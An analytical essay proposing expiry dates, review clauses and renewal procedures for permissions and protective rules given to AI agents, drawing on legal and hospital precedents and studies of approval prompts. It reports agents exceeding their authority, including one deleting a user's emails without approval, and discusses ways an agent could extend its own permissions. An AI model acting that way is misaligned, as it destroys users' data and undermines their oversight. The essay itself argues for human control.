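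The program can do this job because it only has to check who controls the web address. An AI agent could likewise check every day, with little effort, whether a supplier still exists. But it can't use the same method to find out whether its principal still wants to buy from that supplier.

### When a rule can lapse by neglect

Reviewing a rule takes time, and under a sunset clause each deadline also brings a risk that a useful rule will end because nobody responded.

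Suppose there is a 20% chance of this at each deadline, and that losing a sound rule costs $10. The expected loss is $2, so each deadline costs $2.50 instead of 50 cents. For the rule that costs 10 cents a day when stale, the best interval rises from about 60 days to about 135. (The exact equation gives about 155, because λ*T* is no longer very small.)

The 20% is a guess, but people do miss renewals at rates like this. British customers who let an app read their bank account data once had to verify their identity again with the bank every 90 days. Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports a trade association's figure that 20–40% of customers dropped out at that point. Some of them had presumably stopped wanting the app, so fewer than that lapsed through neglect. OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) explains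 that in November 2021 the regulator let customers reconfirm their consent directly with the app's provider instead of through the bank.

Hospital staff do better. *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) studied two Australian hospitals whose software ended antibiotic orders after five days by default. The stop took effect for 34 of the 100 patients sampled. Doctors ended treatment on purpose for 12 of them, continued it for 10 and switched another 10 from a drip to tablets. The other two missed a day or two of treatment by mistake. So two of the 22 patients who still needed antibiotics, about 9%, had a gap. The sample is tiny, but staff saw these patients every day, so 20% is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that a forgotten note to an AI agent lapses while it is still needed.

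If losing the rule would cost $1,000, each deadline costs $200.50, and the formula gives an interval of more than three years for a rule that lasts one year on average. λ*T* is then 3.3, which is too large for the approximation to hold, and the exact equation has no solution. As Leung explains for machines, an inspection has to cost less than it could save. Here a deadline is worth having only if it costs less than *d*/λ, or $36.50, the cost of leaving the rule stale for a year. With a 20% chance of neglect, a potential loss of about $180 is enough to rule out automatic expiry.

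The rule still needs reviews because it can go stale. A review clause brings the cost back down to 50 cents, because the rule continues if nobody answers. Reviews every 60 days would cost about $6 a year, while automatic expiry every 60 days would cost more than $1,200. People will ignore some of these reviews too. If they miss one in five at random, a stale rule stays in force for an average of three quarters of an interval instead of half, and the best interval drops from 60 days to about 49. Missed reviews are therefore a reason to give an expiring rule a longer term, but to review a rule that continues by default more often.

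### Permissions can expire, but protective rules should usually stay

Whether a lapse costs $10 or $1,000 depends largely on the kind of rule. When a permission expires, the principal normally finds out because the agent asks for approval the next time it needs it. When a protective rule expires, the agent makes no such request, so the principal may notice only after something has gone wrong.

A reasonable default is therefore to let permissions expire, so that the AI has to ask again, and to keep protective rules in force until someone deliberately ends them, with a set date for review. This is a proposal, but US law made the same change to a protective instruction that millions of people had given.

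The national do-not-call registry opened in June 2003 and lists phone numbers that most telemarketers may not call. Registrations originally lasted five years, so the first ones would have run out in the summer of 2008, and people who missed the deadline would have started getting sales calls again. By late 2007 the registry had logged more than 144 million numbers, and the Federal Trade Commission was planning a publicity campaign to get people to register again. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's report on the bill, *Do-Not-Call Improvement Act of 2007* (2007), gave confusion and unwanted calls as the reasons to drop the expiry date.

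Congress dropped the expiration date for Do-Not-Call registrations in February 2008. Under the *Do-Not-Call Improvement Act of 2007* (2008), a valid number stays on the list until its owner asks to remove it or the phone company disconnects and reassigns it. The Federal Trade Commission has to check for reassigned numbers periodically. Its *Biennial Report to Congress* (2009) called permanent registration a substantial benefit to consumers. The commission was judging its own program, but the model leads to the same conclusion. An outdated registration does its owner almost no harm, since few people miss sales calls, so even the slight inconvenience of re-registering would outweigh the benefit of a deadline.

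Some permissions are exceptions because letting them lapse does harm. An antibiotic order, which permits nurses to give a drug, is one example. US hospitals must set automatic stop times for drug orders that do not specify a duration or a number of doses. ECRI Institute's *Automated End Times for Orders* (2017) warns that stopping some drugs abruptly may do more harm than giving them for an extra day.

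The three Pennsylvania hospitals in *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* set two time limits for antibiotic orders. Most orders ended after seven days, but doctors could choose 90 days for certain drugs taken long-term to prevent infection. When pharmacists followed up on expired orders, they sorted them by how serious the infection was. Doctors restarted 52 of the 59 orders for the most dangerous conditions, such as sepsis, compared with 140 of the 206 for the least dangerous. The orders that were most dangerous to lose were also the most likely to still be needed, so giving every order the same short time limit would be a bad policy.

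Suppose an AI agent may restart a failed web server at night without asking. If that permission expires on a Saturday, the agent's request to renew it may go unanswered until Monday while the website is down. Letting a permission expire is safe only if the agent will ask again and someone can answer before the delay does much damage. Otherwise, the permission should have a review date but no automatic end.

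### Proposed lifetimes for five rules

The table applies this to five rules that the manager of a small firm might give to one AI office assistant. The lifetimes are proposals, and the costs used to set them are guesses that another firm should replace with its own. The cost of a deadline accounts for a 20% chance of losing a sound rule if the rule would expire automatically.

| Rule | Average time until stale | Cost of each deadline or review | Daily cost once stale | Interval from the formula | Proposed lifetime |
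|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use British spelling | 10 years | £0.50 | £0.01 | 604 days | No end date |
| Pay one supplier's invoices under £500 without asking | 2 years | £4 | £1 | 76 days | 3 months, then ask before paying |
| Never email a certain client | 2 years | £1 | £0.05 | 171 days | No end date, with a review every 6 months |
| Send a report to a named colleague every Monday | 8 years, with a daily check of the staff list | £1.50 | £0.20 | 209 days | 6 months, or until the colleague changes jobs |
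| Forward deliveries while the office is closed | Known date | – | – | – | Until the office reopens |

On this schedule the manager would get about nine questions a year, and separate software would usually have to keep the dates.

The formula gives the spelling preference 20 months, but it is based on the assumption that only a review can reveal a stale rule. The manager reads the assistant's writing every day and will notice the wrong spelling at once, so a deadline would add a question without catching anything the manager would miss.

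For the invoices, each deadline costs £2 for the time to look through recent payments, plus a 20% chance of a £10 loss from a late payment. The most important estimate is the £1 a day that a stale permission would cost, which is equivalent to one wrong £365 payment a year. If a fraudster copied the supplier's invoices and sent one for £499 every week, the stale permission would cost about £71 a day, and the formula would give 9 days. A monthly limit on total payments would probably work better than such a short term, because it reduces the possible loss without asking the manager anything.

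The rule about the client is protective, perhaps because the two firms are in a legal dispute and a careless email could cost £5,000. If each automatic expiry carries a 20% chance of that loss, its expected cost is about £1,000. Leaving the rule stale for two years would cost only £36.50, mainly because staff would have to phone the client instead of emailing. The rule therefore shouldn't expire automatically. The same is true for any loss above about £180, so the £5,000 need not be accurate, but the six-month review interval does depend on the other guesses.

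The Monday report rule usually goes stale when the colleague leaves or changes jobs, which might happen about every two years. The assistant can check the staff list for this, just as the Federal Trade Commission looks up reassigned phone numbers. If the list shows three quarters of the changes that matter, the rule goes stale unnoticed only once in eight years on average, and the best interval doubles from about 105 days to 209. A firm whose staff list is out of date should use the shorter interval. A lapse does little harm here, because the colleague will notice a missing report and can ask for it.

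Forwarding deliveries does not fit the model, because the rule becomes outdated on a date the manager already knows. The only uncertainty is whether the office will reopen on time. If the rule ends too early, parcels are left outside a locked building, which is worse than somebody having to fetch them from the other address because the rule ended too late. So if the builders are unreliable, the manager should set the end date a few days after the planned reopening.

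## How a rule should be renewed or allowed to end

When a standing rule reaches its expiry date, someone has to decide whether to keep it, but very little software for AI agents prompts anyone to do so. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found almost no mechanism that lets a permission expire. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a rule later. They also tried five commercial agents. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder, and an old session still had access when the user reopened it.

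The memory of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is probably the nearest thing to a sunset clause in everyday use. GitHub (2026) launched it with an automatic 28-day expiry to keep stale project notes from building up. According to GitHub's documentation, the limit now applies to notes that go unused.

The procedure proposed here has five steps: notice, a record of use, a choice, a default outcome and a wind-down. Each has a legal precedent, though some precedents worked badly.

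### Notice and a record of use

Reminders from an outside office worked better in Australia than agencies' own lists did in the United States, which is fairly good evidence that someone other than the reviewer should keep track of the dates. For an AI agent, ordinary scheduling software should do this, because an agent that loses a rule from its memory can lose the date too.

A week's notice is probably enough for a three-month permission, and Australia's 18 months is far too long to copy. Where the notice appears may matter more than how early it comes. When antibiotics lapsed by mistake at one hospital, staff had usually not attached the stop notice to the doctor's orders. So a notice about a standing rule should appear in the inbox or conversation where the principal already deals with the agent, not on a settings page.

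The record for each renewal can be modeled on the staff reports in Texas. The evidence that those reports improve decisions is only moderate, because Texas reports its own success rate, but a reviewer can hardly reconsider a rule without new facts. For a standing rule, a few lines would be enough: the rule's text, who set it and why, how often the agent has relied on it since the last renewal, what went wrong, and what will happen if nobody answers.

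Someone has to write down the reason for a rule when it is created, because people forget why they wrote an instruction and are then afraid to delete it. Copilot's memory already records reasons. In an example from GitHub (2026), a note that a version number must match in three places comes with the reason (a mismatch can break the software) and the three lines of code that support the note.

The record also has to describe the rule's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that users' review of the agent's actions had contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A manager can judge a rule from "The assistant paid 11 invoices, £3,190 in total", but not from the name of a setting.

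How often a rule is used can be a misleading guide to whether it should be renewed. If a protective rule has no record of blocked attempts, the danger may have passed, or the agent may simply have obeyed the rule. Deleting whatever goes unused for 28 days is reasonable for notes about code, but it would remove protective rules against rare events. Copilot's timer would also be a poor model for permissions, because it may reset whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses a note. Copilot can check a note against the code, but if every purchase restarted the clock on a spending permission, the agent could extend the permission indefinitely by continuing to spend.

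### The choice and the default

Britain's all-or-nothing votes on its pandemic powers are a good reason to follow Colorado's use of separate bills and decide individually whether to renew, amend, shorten or end each rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar set of options for single actions: approve, reject or modify.

A principal who needs more time to decide can renew a rule for a shorter term, as Australia's employment minister did when remaking the maritime code for only two years. Repeated short extensions can become a way of never deciding, so the software should refuse a second one in a row.

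A renewal prompt should be worded to counter the tendency, seen in the Israeli survey on interrogation, to favour a policy because it already exists. It could ask "Would you give the assistant this permission today?" with no answer preselected. This is a guess from one survey on a very different subject, but trying it would take no extra effort.

If nobody answers a renewal notice, permissions should normally end and protective rules should continue, as do-not-call registrations now do. When a rule continues because nobody answered, the software should log the notice as unanswered. Otherwise the next reviewer may mistake several ignored notices for several approvals.

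### Tasks already under way

A permission may expire while the agent is still using it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside a person's online accounts, argues that revoking an agent's authority should stop pending execution. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has gone. For example, nobody can recall information that a recipient already has.

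An agent should respond differently to revocation and expiry. A principal who revokes a permission may suspect fraud or a malfunction, so the agent should stop at once unless stopping would do more damage. Expiry usually means only that a date has passed, so the agent should finish what it has already committed the principal to and start nothing new. For example, if it has booked the flight for a trip but not the hotel, it should book the hotel rather than leave the trip half-arranged.

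A savings clause lets work already under way continue for a time after a rule expires. The one for Section 702 prevented a sudden halt, but how long it lasted was partly luck. Under a similar clause, an AI agent could extend a permission by starting a long task on the last day. The wind-down should have its own limits, perhaps two days and a fixed spending cap, counted from the rule's end date rather than the start of the task.

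A request for more time should also explain the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a credential can expire in the middle of a task and force a new authorization without anyone reconstructing what the task was for.

### Who may renew a rule

Whoever could grant the rule today should decide whether to renew it or let it end. The agent can assemble the record and make a recommendation, but it should not do what US presidents do with their emergency powers and renew a rule that widens its own permissions.

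An agent can safely be allowed to give up a permission early or keep obeying a restriction past its date, but it may not extend a permission, or loosen or end a protective rule. Some sentences both grant a permission and limit it, so the software should treat any change to them as a possible expansion of the agent's permissions and send it to a person.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a formal version. Every permission has a lifetime τ. When one agent passes a permission to another, the second agent's lifetime can be shorter but never longer:

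τ(second agent) ≤ τ(first agent)

A separate controller periodically reissues any permission that has to last and logs each renewal. Existing products have parts of this design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that by default blocks an agent's attempts to change its own permission settings. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a note in Copilot's online memory only marks the note down, and a person has to open the settings to delete it permanently.

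The limit has to be in software that the agent cannot override. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. Instead, it began deleting them from her inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent apparently lost the instruction when it compressed the mailbox into its working memory. A mail program that refused to delete emails without a click from Yue would have stopped the agent.

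An agent's recommendation could also sway the person reviewing a rule. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the input to its automated check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Including those messages and the results of the agent's tools made the check perform worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. A human reviewer could get similar protection if the facts came directly from the software's logs and the agent's recommendation appeared below them, or only after the reviewer had given a first answer.

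### Absent principals, successors and company rules

Before going on holiday, a principal should name a deputy who can extend a permission once, for a short time. Somebody usually ends up deciding, as the governor's agencies did in Idaho, and it is better to know in advance who that will be. If a permission has no deputy and the agent would need it before the principal returns, it should have a review date instead of an automatic end.

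When someone leaves a job, the permissions they gave an AI should end after a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless their successor renews them. A permission reflects one person's judgement of a risk, and the successor may judge it differently. The precedent is slight: two national emergencies declared by President Trump ended under President Biden. Protective rules should pass to the successor with their reasons attached, because people are slower to delete instructions that someone else wrote.

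Copilot's memory already divides notes in roughly this way. GitHub says personal preferences stay tied to the user who created them, while project owners can review and delete the facts their contributors share. Finding all the copies of a deleted note is harder. Ding and colleagues point out that when someone leaves a group or withdraws a contribution, the deletion has to reach every copy that other agents made, and that research on shared memory rarely tests whether it does.

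An employee should be able to give an agent less freedom than the company's rule allows, but not more, and should not be able to renew a permission past the company's expiry date. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term "meta-permissions" for rules about who may grant which permissions. The company itself should renew its rules and tell the affected employees, since they may know that a rule no longer works.

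Old user rules can also come back when a company rule ends. In Claude Code, Anthropic's automatic mode suspends a user's broadest permissions without deleting them, and they apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode. GitHub lets a project's administrators switch off Copilot's memory for it, but the stored facts remain (GitHub, 2026). A rule's time limit should keep running while the rule is suspended, so that a three-month permission granted before a company ban does not take effect again when the company lifts the ban a year later.

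### How carefully people answer

Renewal depends on a person reading the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Like renewal rates, this figure alone doesn't prove much about whether users read the prompts, since most of the commands were probably safe.

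Anthropic also ran a more direct test, similar to planting stale rules among real ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

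Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players did far better, missing about a third of the threats over 409,000 decisions. But about a third of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were being tested. People probably look harder when they expect trouble, so they are likely to check renewal prompts less carefully, since most rules that come up for renewal will be fine.

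In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An agent should therefore not infer from twenty quick approvals that its principal wants a standing permission.

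A more awkward finding concerns the default proposed above, in which an expired permission becomes a request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

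People who had set rules approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything case by case. The groups saw slightly different prompts, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Even so, letting a permission expire so that the AI has to ask again protects a principal less than it seems to. If a permission has become dangerous, the principal should end it and forbid the action.

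Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. This is encouraging because a renewal question with a proper record is more like a plan, in that it describes a course of action that users can change. But people may reject plans because they want better work from the agent, and a stale permission gives them no such reason to look closely.

### Avoiding overload

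Asking less often should help but will not be enough, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. It is better to remove the need to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely, cut its permission prompts by 84%. Similarly, a monthly spending cap enforced by the bank could replace several permissions to spend.

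The principal could limit the remaining questions to, say, five a week. Once that limit is reached, the least important permissions would lapse without the principal being asked, and protective rules would stay in force until the principal is asked about them in a later week.

Alabama's hurried votes and the expiry of Idaho's entire code are strong evidence against large batches, but not against small ones like Australia's thematic reviews. Three permissions that concern the same supplier could share one record of payments, so asking about them in three different weeks would be wasteful. A sensible compromise is to group rules that depend on the same facts, stagger the groups, and require a separate answer for each rule, with no "renew all" button. Nobody has tested whether people answer five questions at once more carefully than fifty, although the decline over Anthropic's long sessions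 suggests they would.

The agent could also wait and ask when it next needs the permission. It would then never ask about a permission that nobody needs any more, and the principal would have a real case to consider. But the principal would also want the task finished, and so might be tempted to approve, and the need may arise at night. Asking on a set date lets the principal decide more calmly, though with less context.

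Asking about renewal at the next use is probably better for permissions that the agent rarely uses and that can wait a few hours. Permissions that are used often or urgently need a notice before they expire. Protective rules should come up for renewal only on a set date, because otherwise the agent would ask just when it was about to do what the rule forbids. Scheduled tasks also need a set date because they run when nobody is watching.

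### Annoyance and surprise

Reminders annoy people, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests lead users to grant broad, lasting approvals. Claude Code's users seem to have done this. By June 2026, 49.5% of those active on the command line had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. An expiry scheme that prompts users too often could therefore leave them with worse permissions than before.

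This is a good reason to set no expiry date for trivial preferences, and to lengthen a rule's term, as Colorado does, when the principal has renewed the rule several times after evidently looking at the record.

Lapses also surprise people, even after a notice. The software should tell the principal when a rule ends, keep the rule's text and the reason it ended, and make the rule easy to restore. Ding and colleagues found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, so developers would have to build much of this. Restoring a rule should start a new term, since the principal is making a fresh decision.

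### Whether the agent could judge for itself

The most serious objection is that expiry dates and renewal reviews may be unnecessary, because a capable agent could tell when a rule no longer applies. A good human assistant stops forwarding parcels when the office reopens, without waiting to be told. An AI agent sees every use of a rule and can check prices, staff lists and project files daily, whereas a fixed date is nearly always too early or too late. Human review isn't an impressive alternative either. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. If people are that careless, sending them more questions may add a step without improving their decisions.

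An agent should look for changed facts and tell its principal early when a rule seems doubtful. It should also be free to stop using a permission that no longer fits the circumstances. For small, reversible actions, a separate automated check may well work better than review by a bored principal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents standing permissions for such tasks by default.

But whether a rule still applies often depends on what the principal wants, which may not be recorded in any file. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous from their text, but consent is harder to judge. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded the user's intent, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said covered the action. An agent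 deciding whether January's permission covers a purchase in June must make the same kind of judgement. The sample is small and newer models probably do better, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If an agent wrongly decides that a protective rule has ended, the principal may also learn of the mistake only from the damage it causes. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. Errors that common make a date and a second decision-maker worth some inconvenience. Better models would justify longer terms and fewer questions, but they would not by themselves justify letting an agent lift its own restrictions, because the principal would still have no way of knowing which were in force.

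### One renewal round

Suppose the manager of the small firm set four of the five example rules in early January and added the delivery rule in May, when builders closed the office. In the last week of June, three rules are due for a decision and the office is about to reopen. The question about invoices comes in its own message because it involves money, and the other three questions come together in a second message.

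| Rule | What the record contains | Manager's answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use British spelling | – | No question | 0 |
| Pay one supplier's invoices under £500 | 11 payments since April, £3,190 in total, two of them for the same amount in one week | Renew for three months, with a new limit of £1,500 a month | 4 |
| Never email a certain client | Reason: a legal dispute. Staff asked for an email twice, and the assistant refused | Continue, with the next review in January | 2 |
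| Send the Monday report | 25 reports sent, and the colleague is still in the same job | Renew for six months | 1 |
| Forward deliveries | Ends on 5 July, four days after the planned reopening | Confirm the date | 1 |

The round has four questions and takes an assumed eight minutes. Most of that time goes to the two identical payments, which turn out to be for separate orders. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the manager would answer the four questions in about half a minute, which is too little time to look at the payments.

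The following week, the personnel department changes the colleague's title from accounts assistant to accounts officer. The AI assistant checks the staff list daily and treats the new title as a change of job, so the Monday report rule ends. The software sends the manager a notice, but the manager doesn't read it. On Monday the colleague asks the assistant where the report is.

The assistant should not restore the rule just because the colleague asks, since someone who really had moved departments might ask for the report too. It sends the manager a fifth question, with the old rule and both job titles. The manager restores the rule and changes its condition to "until the colleague leaves the accounts team". This takes a minute, and the report arrives that afternoon. The whole round, including the repair, has taken five questions and nine minutes.

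The builders finish on time, and the delivery rule ends on 5 July. One parcel is already on its way to the other address. The assistant lets that delivery go ahead, because fetching the parcel is easier than recalling it.

At this pace, the nine planned questions a year would take the manager about 23 minutes. Sixty similar rules would require 108 questions and more than four and a half hours, so a manager with that many would have to let some minor permissions expire without being asked about renewing them.
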